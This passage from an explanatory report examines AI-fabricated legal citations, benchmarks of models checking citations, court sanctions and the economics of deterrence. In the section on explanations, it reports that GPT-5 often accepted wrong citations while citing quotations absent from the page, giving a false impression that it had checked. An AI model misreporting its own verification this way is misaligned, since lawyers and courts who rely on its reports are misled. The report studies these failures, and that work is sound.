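| False quotation | One or two words replaced by synonyms | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | Altered rule or a model's false summary | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can expose the first two kinds of error. Detecting the other three requires the text of the decision. GPT-5 spent 37% of its steps searching inside opinions. The weakest model, Qwen3-8B, spent only 15% that way and nearly half looking up citations, so it was mostly checking whether sources existed.

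The perfect scores probably overstate how well GPT-5 would do on real fakes. The researchers' non-existent cases cited series of law reports that do not exist, whereas chatbots often put an invented case in a real series. The score for wrong pages is also uncertain, because it has a margin of error of 16 points and an earlier version of the test put it at 18.2%. Free databases often leave out the official page numbers, so some of these references were impossible to check.

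The agent also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made before chatbots existed. One brief cited volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276, and a wrong digit like this can make a real case look invented.

### False alarms

GPT-5's overall score of 55.0% is its F1, which combines two rates. One is recall, another name for the catch rate. The other is precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, which was 40.8% for GPT-5. The formula is:

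F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For GPT-5 this gives 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ 1.252, or 0.550 (55.0%), so the score is calculated from overall precision and recall rather than averaged across the five error types. Precision of 0.408 means that about 59 of every 100 warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher F1, 68.8%, because 76.1% of its warnings were correct, although it caught only 62.8% of the errors. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a lawyer might reasonably prefer GPT-5 if a missed error could lead to sanctions and a false alarm takes a few minutes to check.

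Some false alarms came from gaps in the records. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them as false, and Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, removed this obstacle by giving each model the cited text. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and a smaller set from legal briefs. Verma altered them by substituting an unrelated case, substituting another case cited in the same document, or changing only the page number. When a citation included a page number, Verma provided only that page. Each model was asked whether the text supported the claim and why.

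Across 14 set-ups, the models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. In court opinions, they caught 74% to 93% of the cases taken from the same document, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. In briefs, they caught 52% to 83% of the wrong pages.

The explanations could also mislead. One altered citation pointed to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City instead of the page with the quoted words, which were about reading statements in context. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation included a supporting quotation that is not on the cited page. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page, about two-thirds of its explanations contained a claim of this kind. A lawyer who read only the explanation would think GPT-5 had checked that the page supported the citation.

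A wrong page number is often a minor mistake, because the case may still support the claim on another page, so these results do not show that models miss half of all serious misrepresentations. In a small extra test, Verma replaced the correct case with one that the correct case had criticised or distinguished (explained why it did not apply). The models caught 68% to 100% of these substitutions, with 33 to 37 examples of each kind. Three legal analysts also disagreed with some of the labels in the main test, so a few of the altered citations may have been acceptable.

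False alarms matter more when errors are rare. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 82.0% of wrong-page citations in briefs and wrongly flagged 14.4% of good ones. If a court used it to check 1,000 citations, of which 20 (2%) pointed to the wrong page, the model would catch about 16 of the errors but also flag about 141 good citations. Only about one warning in ten would be correct. If 250 of the 1,000 citations were wrong, it would catch 205 and raise 108 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be correct.

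This table applies the results for briefs to the 2% example.

| Checker | Errors caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 53 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with page-checking instructions | 15 | 70 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 117 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 16 | 141 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 498 | 3% |

The page-checking instructions required the model to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page and that the page supports the claim. Verma concludes that they made models more likely to flag any citation without making them better at telling good from bad. That fits most of the models, but Claude Opus 4.6 looks like an exception. Its catch rate in briefs rose from 54.0% to 77.3%, while its false alarms rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%. The briefs contained at most 145 citations whose page numbers could be altered,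 so this result needs a larger test.

A checker can save work even if most of its warnings are wrong. With the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 would leave a clerk about 85 citations to read instead of 1,000, and those 85 would include 15 of the 20 errors. But the clerk could miss the other five errors by treating the remaining 915 citations as verified.

### Whether fakes distract from subtler errors

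Invented cases are easy to expose, so they may draw attention away from other errors. A lawyer who has confirmed that every case exists may think the checking is finished, and software that reports every citation as "found" encourages this. Verma warns that such tools would miss citations to real cases that do not support the claim. A judge who finds two invented cases may also have enough reason to reject a brief without checking the other 30 citations, and any subtler errors in those would never enter the record.

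But a fake citation is also a useful sign that nobody checked the document. Three weeks before *Farris*, the same court sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.* (2026), an opinion by Judge John Bush. Besides fake citations, their briefs contained false quotations and real cases that did not support the argument, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The lawyers repeatedly quoted a sentence about frivolous claims from *Adcock-Ladd v. Secretary of the Treasury*, but that case is about which local market should set a lawyer's fees.

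A court can therefore use fake citations to decide which briefs are worth a support check. In the example above, most warnings were false alarms because only 2% of citations were wrong. If a court used the checker only on briefs that contained a fake citation, and a quarter of the citations in those briefs were wrong, most warnings would be correct.

Checking that cases exist can warn a reader about misdescribed cases only if the drafting tool sometimes invents cases. In *Farris*, the authorities the judges questioned were all real, and the first clue was a file name that Howe could easily have changed. If a company stops its tool from inventing cases but the tool may still misdescribe real ones, readers lose a useful warning.

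False quotations can partly replace that warning, because searching a decision for a phrase takes little more effort than looking up the case. Verma found that when GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search could have caught most of those errors, although it would need to allow for the brackets and omissions lawyers use when they shorten quotations.

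False quotations and misstated holdings also appear together in real filings. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute over military health coverage, the plaintiff told the court that a government lawyer's filing contained both, and the court's review confirmed it. A checker with little time could therefore look up every case first, then search for every quotation, and read most closely wherever either search fails. A brief that wrongly paraphrases a real case without quoting it would pass both searches, so someone would have to read the case to find the error.

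## Opponents who have a reason to look

In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer often has the strongest reason to take the time to read a cited case. The argument that adversarial systems catch AI errors assumes that the opponent reads the document, can check it, gains by exposing an error, and can report it to someone with the power to act. All four conditions held in *Mata*, and the airline's lawyers alerted the court within two weeks.

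They also held in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, where the careless lawyer worked for the government. Derence Fivehouse was challenging a change in the drugs that a military health programme covers, and Rudy Renfer, an assistant US attorney, opposed his request to add documents to the record. In his reply, Fivehouse pointed out invented quotations and misdescribed decisions in Renfer's filing, and the court wrote that "Fivehouse was right". One of Renfer's citations ran to page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. Renfer first blamed a clerical mistake. He admitted only under questioning in March 2026 that he had saved another file over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up.

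Fivehouse seems to have done this without a lawyer. Cringely's *How GenAI is not yet ready for law* describes him as a retired Air Force colonel representing himself. A Bloomberg Law reporter's post, reproduced on Democratic Underground, also calls him a self-represented plaintiff.

### What the opponent reads

In *Landberg v. City of New York* (2026), a woman who had tripped on a loose brick sued a landowner and the city, lost, and appealed. While preparing for oral argument, the judges noticed that her lawyer's brief cited at least three cases that appeared to be fictitious and ten more that it misrepresented. Neither defendant's lawyer had raised the problem. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the city's lawyer said she had read the brief but focused on the part about the city. That is a normal way to save time when several parties share a case, but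 it means that only one opposing lawyer may closely read a passage aimed at one defendant.

Opponents don't check some passages. In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), an immigration appeal, the two non-existent cases and a false quotation were in the section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely the appeals court will examine the earlier decision. The two sides often agree on that standard, so the opponent has nothing to dispute. The lawyer had copied the cases from another brief, according to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). A fake citation in such a passage may do little harm in the first case, but other lawyers can copy it into their own briefs.

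The order of filing also matters. In *Mata* and *Fivehouse*, the opponent flagged the errors in a reply it was writing anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* reports that the retailer Overstock did the same in a patent case. But a reply is normally the last brief, so the other side can't answer it in writing. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyers spotted six invented cases in the defendant's opening brief. In reply, the defendant admitted "a serious error" and then cited more invented cases.

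An opponent also can't check a document that the other side has not handed over. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a child. Her written record referred three times to *R v J*, an appeal decision that does not exist. A chief crown prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, and Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the child's lawyers then found the fake citation. By 15 October the prosecutor had signed a statement explaining it, so the lawyers took about a week at most to find an error that had been in the record for more than five months. The judgment does not mention AI, although the Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search.

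### Whether the opponent can check it

A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can easily look up the cases that a self-represented litigant cites, but Liu and colleagues note that the litigant usually has no subscription. Fivehouse had an advantage because Renfer misquoted real federal appeals court decisions, which anyone can read free online. He would have found it harder to prove that an obscure case did not exist.

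The adversarial check probably works better against the weaker side's errors, which may distort the lists of known cases. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 160 American cases involving self-represented litigants in Charlotin's database, compared with 114 involving lawyers. About 90% of the law firms in those 114 cases had 25 lawyers or fewer. In Britain, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classifies 64% of his entries as involving self-represented litigants and 18% as involving lawyers. People without lawyers may well file more fakes, since many rely on free chatbots. But they also tend to face opponents equipped to catch those fakes, so the lists can't show how much of the gap comes from a difference in error rates.

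### What the opponent gains

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer used ChatGPT to "enhance" his appeal briefs. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and that the reply brief contained many more fake citations. The court discovered the fabrications, and the opposing lawyers apparently learned of them from the court. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration appeal, about half of the cited cases either did not exist or were falsely attributed to the Seventh Circuit, the court hearing the appeal. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the judges found the problem in this case too. The judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed, and suggested that pointing out the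 fakes would have strengthened its brief.

In *Noland*, *Landberg* and *Perez-Castillo*, the side that missed the fakes had already won once and went on to win the appeal. That may partly explain why it missed them. A lawyer who expects to win on the main point has little to gain from looking up the other side's authorities, and the client may not want to pay for it.

Three incidents involving the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner suggest how much motive matters in catching errors. In one, the other side's reply identified errors in the firm's own appeal brief, as a partner admitted in a statement published by the legal writer David Lat. The firm later missed AI errors in a filing by a lawyer from another firm on the same side. But in April 2026 it caught errors by an opponent, the large firm Sullivan & Cromwell, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The firm had the resources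 to check citations in all three cases, but different lawyers may have handled them, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Courts sometimes make the careless side pay for the opponent's work. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. An Alabama lawyer owed his opponents $55,597 for the time they spent on his misstatements of law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In Oregon, Chief Judge Lagesen awarded $8,044.25 in *Williams v. Honl* (2026). But opponents can't count on payment. In *Tovar v. American Automatic Fire Suppression*, a San Diego judge was "deeply troubled" by a large firm's citations but refused to impose sanctions because the plaintiff had not followed certain procedural rules, according to The Volokh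 Conspiracy's *Court Concludes Filings (from >250-Lawyer Firm) Contained AI Hallucinations* (2025).

These awards also do not pay for routine checking. Suppose checking a brief's citations costs a client $400 and one brief in 100 contains a fake. Clients would then pay an average of $40,000 for each fake found. An award the size of the Illinois one would cover that, and one the size of the Oregon award would cover about a fifth. But the money goes to the one client whose opponent filed the fake, and the other 99 get nothing back. The check is better value when the lawyer has to read the cases anyway to answer them.

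Exposing a fake citation may also not help the opponent win, because a chatbot can invent a case that states the law correctly. After the English prosecutor said that she had meant to cite a different decision, *R v JTB*, the child's lawyers tried to add a new ground to their challenge, arguing that the legal principles in her record were not in that decision either, and were wrong. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but rejected the ground, because it did not accept that any of the principles was wrong in law. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes the judges on whether the error affected the challenge: "Our firm answer is no". The court in *Fivehouse* likewise considered Renfer's legal arguments valid, though it reprimanded him for the citations.

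A lawyer who has also filed unchecked AI output has another reason to stay quiet, and is unlikely to be checking anyone else's. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in Mississippi between a lawyer and a city, both sides filed briefs with invented citations. In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and blamed their "practice of blindly relying on technology", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. If more lawyers draft with AI without checking the output, more cases will have careless lawyers on both sides.

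### Who finds the errors more often

There appears to be no count of how often the court, rather than the opponent, finds the error. Pfefferkorn's 114 cases include errors identified by the court, the opponent, or both, and her analysis does not separate them. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that opponents often point out fakes and that judges sometimes do. The cases here fit that pattern, but published decisions are a poor sample. When a judge finds a fake that both sides' lawyers missed, the opinion is more striking and may attract more coverage.

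Judges are not a dependable backup either. Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling part of a California case, at first believed a brief's fake citations and "almost" put them into an order, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). In an earlier CPS case, about extradition, the court had two non-existent authorities in its papers when it decided whether to allow the appeal, and nobody identified them. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the prosecution's own junior barrister later questioned them internally, shortly before the other side did. The prosecution's next written argument left them out without explaining why. If the other side had not asked, the fakes might never have been recorded.

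A court could estimate how many fakes get past both opponents and clerks by having a clerk check a sample of briefs without seeing the opponents' objections. Suppose opponents find 60 fakes in the sample, the clerk finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The clerk found half of the opponents' 60, which suggests that the clerk catches about half of all fakes and that the sample contains about 100. Together they found 80 different fakes, so about 20 got past both. The method assumes that the two checks are independent. Both would probably catch the most obvious fakes, which would make the lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

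### A duty to check the other side's citations

American lawyers must report another lawyer's serious misconduct if they know about it, but according to UIC Law Library, they have no duty to investigate every filing by an opponent. Courts have started to expect more. In *Noland*, the court refused to award the winning side its legal fees because that side's lawyers "did not alert the court to the fabricated citations". LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggested that this might be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers must detect an opponent's fake citations.

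Two months later, a Minnesota court went further in *Nuvola v. Wright*, writing that a lawyer's duty to answer the other side's arguments includes "a basic cite-check" of the authorities behind them. But it did not penalise the lawyer who had not done one, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*.

A California dispute over visits to a pet dog had a harsher result. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter to the lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. Torres's lawyer not only missed the fakes when she replied but also cited them in a draft order, which the trial court adopted. Torres appealed because the order relied on fake cases. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that he had lost the right to complain, since his own lawyer had submitted the draft.

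Supporters of a duty to check the other side's citations argue that the opponent has to read the brief anyway and that courts have no time to spare. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), a federal court in Texas wrote that it expects all parties to point out citation errors, because uncaught errors could lead to a decision with no basis in law. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these rulings, told the ABA Journal that representing a client zealously includes reading the cases the other side relies on. Checking also takes less work than it used to. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) notes that the judges in *Dec* pointed out that lawyers can submit whole briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis to check the citations.

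Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, sees "a slippery slope" in sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate. He told the ABA Journal that lawyers used to check an opponent's citation only if it seemed off or supported an unusual point. Under a broader duty to check, the careful side's client would pay for the other side's carelessness, although the lawyer who chose the cases could check them at lower cost. According to Demir, a proposed Texas rule instead puts the burden on the person who signs a filing. A duty on lawyers also would not help a self-represented opponent who has no access to a database.

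A narrow duty would avoid most of these objections. Lawyers who dispute a point need to read the cases behind it, so confirming that those cases exist adds almost no work. They should have to report any fake they find. The refusal of fees in *Noland* is harder to justify. The clients had to defend against a frivolous appeal, and the court left them with the bill because of something their lawyers had missed. The threat of losing fees may make other lawyers look more carefully, but only in cases where a court might have awarded fees.

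### Cases with no opponent

A court can issue a default judgment when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit. It can also hear an urgent application from one side before the other side knows about it. In both situations, nobody with a reason to attack the filing has read it, so the judge or a clerk must do any checking.

The usual substitute for an opponent is a stricter duty of honesty. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer in a one-sided hearing to disclose all the material facts they know, including those that hurt their client. This helps when a lawyer is tempted to leave something out, but not when the lawyer believes an invented case is real, as Schwartz did when he first filed in *Mata*.

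Default judgments are common in American debt-collection suits, where a firm may file many nearly identical claims. An invented case in the firm's template could therefore reach many courts with no opponent to check it. The databases leave out fakes that nobody caught, so the small number of known examples is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Lee told the Guardian that his British list may show only the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower-court rulings go unpublished.

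Something similar happens in contested cases when a busy judge asks one side to draft the order. John Browning, a former Texas appeals judge, thinks it "frighteningly likely" that more courts will sign drafts containing fake cases, according to Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. The other side may see the draft but, having already lost, may not reread the citations.

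A court with time to check only some of its filings would probably catch more fake citations by starting with the unopposed ones. It could look up every case cited in an application for a default judgment and rely more on the opponent to check citations in a dispute between two well-funded firms.

### Volunteer critics in science

A scientific paper has no assigned opponent after publication. Readers who find a mistake can write to the journal or post a comment on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers. Some volunteers do this on a large scale, such as the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik, who has reported duplicated images in thousands of papers.

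These critics can usually read the paper and check its references as easily as a lawyer can check a brief. But they have much less to gain, because no court will award them fees, and they may make enemies in their own field or be sued. In 2023 a Harvard professor sued the three researchers behind the blog Data Colada after they questioned data in several of her papers. A judge dismissed the claims against them the following year, but they still had to defend themselves over work they had done voluntarily.

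Critics of a paper also have no judge to rule on their objections. A journal editor can correct or retract the paper, but usually has no fixed deadline for answering a complaint, so a critic may wait years while other scientists can keep citing it. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers could put their objection in a brief that the court had to consider before ruling on the case.

Volunteers can look across a whole literature, which gives them one advantage over litigants. The *Lancet* audit, for instance, could compare papers from many journals, whereas a lawyer normally reads only the filings in one case. An invented reference that looks like a typing error in one paper is more suspicious if it appears in ten.

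Law also has a few volunteers of this kind, including Charlotin and Lee, but they mostly collect errors that a court or an opponent has already found. By December 2025 Charlotin was adding five or six cases a day, up from two or three in September. "It's really starting to feel a bit too much," he told Bloomberg Government, and nobody has a duty to take over if he stops.

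## Signatures, sanctions and whether they deter

In American federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a signature on every filing, even one that no opponent will read. At least one lawyer must sign, or the party personally if they have no lawyer. The signer is responsible for everything in the document, even if another person or an AI drafted it.

### What a signature certifies

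Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as delay; that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law; that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will; and that its denials of the other side's facts are justified. An invented case fails the second requirement because there is no existing law behind it. According to Crushendo's *Rule 11*, the rule also applies to "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who learns that a case is fake and keeps relying on it breaks the rule even if the original filing was an honest mistake.

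According to the summary in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, the signer of a filing certifies it to the best of their knowledge "after a reasonable inquiry", so the signature doesn't guarantee that the filing is correct. Courts judge that inquiry by what a competent lawyer would have done in the time available. Sincere belief in a fake case is therefore no defence if the lawyer never looked it up, but a lawyer who looked in a sensible place may avoid sanctions. In *Gharavi v. Google* (2026), a lawyer cited a Wisconsin case that did not exist, and the California court refused to impose sanctions. According to the entry in Charlotin's database, the court attributed the error to the lawyer's reliance on Bloomberg Law, a research service, and found it neither reckless nor in bad faith.

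An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must send the motion to the other side at least 21 days before filing it. If the other side withdraws or corrects the challenged paper in that time, the opponent can't file the motion. This gets errors fixed quickly, but a careless lawyer may pay nothing under the rule if the opponent, rather than the judge, notices the error. A judge can act without the 21-day wait by ordering the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. In the federal courts of New York, the judge must then find bad faith, which is why Judge Castel wrote so much in *Mata* about what the two lawyers knew and when. The rule's official purpose is deterrence, and it limits any penalty to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others in the same position.

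Courts can also punish bad-faith conduct under their inherent power, which needs no written rule. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), when it upheld an order to pay nearly $1 million in legal fees. Rule 11 applies only to civil cases in federal trial courts, so appeals courts rely on their inherent power and their own rules.

Professional ethics rules add a separate duty. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on generative AI. LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) reports that, under the opinion, lawyers should never submit AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task, and the opinion suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking. That now looks too lenient for citations, given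 how often Magesh and colleagues found false statements or unsupported citations in such tools. The opinion is only advisory, because each state writes its own rules for lawyers.

England's High Court decided two cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). It held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, and that the same duty applies when they rely on research by somebody else. In the first case, a barrister challenging a London council over housing for a homeless man cited five cases that do not exist. In the second, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had taken the research from his own client.

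English judges can respond to errors in AI-generated work with anything from a public reprimand or a costs order to contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. In one case, the judges thought a barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because she was very junior. They referred her to her regulator. They also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such errors, and warned that courts would ask at future hearings whether they had.

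### Certification rules

Some courts want a more specific promise than Rule 11 requires. In 2023 Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, ordered lawyers in his cases to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had checked every citation. In 2026 Florida amended its court rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (quoted by UNC Law Library). Texas has proposed that signers also vouch for their quotations and descriptions of holdings. Demir reports that California's state bar has proposed adding a similar duty to its rule on honesty towards courts.

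The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certification rule for the whole circuit but declined to adopt it.

A certificate probably has little effect on a lawyer who signs standard wording without reading it. Pfefferkorn suggests making every lawyer in every court declare that they understand AI's failings, but expects some to sign and still file an unchecked AI brief. A specific promise can still make punishment easier, because a lawyer who has certified that every case exists can't later argue that a quick read for grammar was a reasonable inquiry.

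Florida's wording also has an advantage over a rule like Baylson's that requires lawyers to disclose AI use. Florida's wording applies to every authority, so the court doesn't have to find out which tool a lawyer used, which is often impossible. By Vaquill's count, Charlotin's database records the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of its 587 American entries involving lawyers.

### How candour changes the penalty

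A lawyer's response to questions about a citation can affect the penalty as much as the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. When the lawyers filed a motion to correct their errors, they did not apologise or disclose that they had used AI. The court wrote that if they had done both, "lesser sanctions may have been warranted".

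Neither court said how much smaller the penalty would have been. A Delaware case allows a closer comparison, because three lawyers shared responsibility for one brief with invented authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found all three had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, took responsibility for the errors, but he had also received the brief at the last minute, so the judge may have spared him because he was less at fault.

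A correction has to fix the argument as well as the citation. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly established. According to Vaquill, the court called this a coverup. The case led to the largest American money penalty against lawyers in the database, $110,204.38.

In Colorado, a lawyer named Crabill discovered the problem before a hearing, did not tell the judge, and falsely blamed an intern. He received a suspension of a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

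Leniency for lawyers who admit an error encourages them to correct it quickly, as the lawyers in *Mata* failed to do. But it also reduces the penalty for not checking that a lawyer who plans to apologise if caught can expect. Courts can encourage both checking and prompt correction by starting from a high penalty and reducing it for candour without removing it. The Sixth Circuit did something like this in *Farris*, where Howe admitted his mistake but still lost his fee and was removed from the case.

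### Policies and warnings that lawyers ignore

Internal rules meant to prevent errors gave little protection to Pinsent Masons, a large British firm, according to Goodman in the Law Society Gazette (June 2026). A junior associate used an AI tool that the firm was piloting to prepare material for *Cork v Smith*, an insolvency case. When the judge, Mullen, questioned a citation, the associate replied with an explanation that was also AI-generated and inaccurate.

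Mullen obtained the transcript of the associate's exchange with the tool, and it contained repeated reminders to check citations against authoritative legal sources. Goodman notes that most firms' policies require staff to tell the partner in charge when they use AI on a case, but the lawyers responsible for this case did not know the associate had used it. Mullen criticised the firm's supervision. The firm apologised and reported itself to the solicitors' regulator.

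The associate had seen the warnings many times, which may be part of the problem. A reminder that appears beside every answer, correct or not, doesn't help people tell which citation is wrong, and they soon stop reading it.

Knowing a firm's AI policy well doesn't guarantee accurate filings either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. He still filed quotations that did not exist, and his correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

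### The filer's decision as a formula

Economists often treat deterrence as a comparison of costs. A lawyer who cares only about money will check a draft if:

cost of checking < (chance the draft contains an error) × (chance of detection) × (penalty)

In a hypothetical case, checking a brief's 20 citations would cost $600 and the penalty would be $3,000. By Vaquill's count, $3,000 is the median amount in the American lawyer entries that record a dollar figure, although those figures mix fines with orders to pay the other side's fees.

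If a model invents each citation independently with probability *p*, the chance that a draft with 20 citations contains at least one fake is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. At the 6.57% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, that chance is 74%. If every fake were detected, the expected penalty would be 0.74 × $3,000, or about $2,230, so checking pays once the chance of detection exceeds $600 ÷ $2,230, or about 27%. At the best older model's rate of 1.23%, the chance of a fake falls to 22%, and checking pays only if the chance of detection exceeds about 91%.

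The last column of this table uses a larger penalty of $13,000 to include the risk to the lawyer's licence.

| Fabrication rate per citation | Chance of a fake among 20 citations | Detection needed at $3,000 | Detection needed at $13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | 74% | 27% | 6% |
| 1.23% | 22% | 91% | 21% |
| 0.5% (hypothetical) | 10% | Checking never pays | 48% |

A fixed penalty therefore deters less as tools improve. Courts would have to raise the penalty from $3,000 to about $10,200 to keep the break-even point at 27% after the fabrication rate fell to 1.23%.

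A better model could put more fakes in front of judges. If courts detect half of all briefs that contain a fake, lawyers who follow the formula all check the worse model's work, so no fakes reach judges. None of them check the better model's work, and about 22 in every 100 briefs contain a fake.

The calculation assumes that checking is perfect and that a brief with five fakes is no easier to catch than a brief with one. Fakes may cluster in some drafts, which would lower the chance that any given draft contains one. Ordinary requests may also produce fewer fakes than the prompts used to measure these fabrication rates.

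The $600 is also more than a lawyer needs to spend to catch fabricated citations alone. At $300 an hour, it buys six minutes per citation, enough to find a case and read a passage. Checking only that each case exists takes perhaps two minutes per citation, or $200 for the whole brief. That check would be worth its cost once the chance of detection exceeded 9% at the higher fabrication rate and 30% at the lower one. Cheaper checking can therefore offset some of the deterrence lost as tools improve, but a lawyer who does only the $200 check will miss citations to real cases that don't support the argument.

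Most lawyers in the database paid no recorded penalty. Only 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers list a penalty above $1. Of 18 American lawyer cases from January 2026 in Charlotin's list, one records a money penalty, of $7,000, and half ended with only a warning or no recorded sanction. However, a few very large awards pull the average penalty above the median.

Lawyers can lose more than the fine. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries, or about 20%. If a sanction costs a lawyer $50,000 in lost work (a guess, for illustration), this adds about $10,000 to the expected penalty, bringing it to the $13,000 in the table.

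Some lawyers lose the case or the client as well. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute, and that the lawyer had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In New York, a judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, and the lawyer later had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Losses that large make checking worthwhile even if a lawyer is fairly unlikely to be caught.

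One likely reason lawyers still skip checking is that they underestimate the chance that the draft contains an error. If a lawyer thinks that chance is zero, even a large penalty gives them no reason to check. Schwartz testified to something like this in *Mata*.

A survey of 380 Indian law students gives this some support (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*). It found that 81.6% knew that citing invented cases could lead to contempt proceedings. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for those who never had. Finding fakes may lead students to check more, but students who check more also find more fakes, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

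### Do sanctions keep lawyers checking?

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, uses a different inequality, which describes the person who evaluates work and decides whether to inspect it closely. Inspection is worthwhile when:

*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*

Here *g* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliably inspection can distinguish cheap AI output from work based on long human learning. The quality gap Δ*q* is how much more the work based on human learning is worth to the evaluator, and *c* is the cost of inspecting one item. If the gap is $1,000 and *g* is 0.5, an inspection is worth up to $500.

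As AI output gets harder to tell apart from careful human work, *g* falls and evaluators stop inspecting. They then pay the same for both kinds of work, and people who spent years learning can no longer cover their costs. As those people leave, the average quality of the remaining work falls, which lowers the going rate and drives out more skilled people.

Cao sorts fields into four stages by how far checking has eroded.

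| Stage | Cao's example | What happens to checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinical medicine | Doctors still review AI output because patients' safety is at stake |
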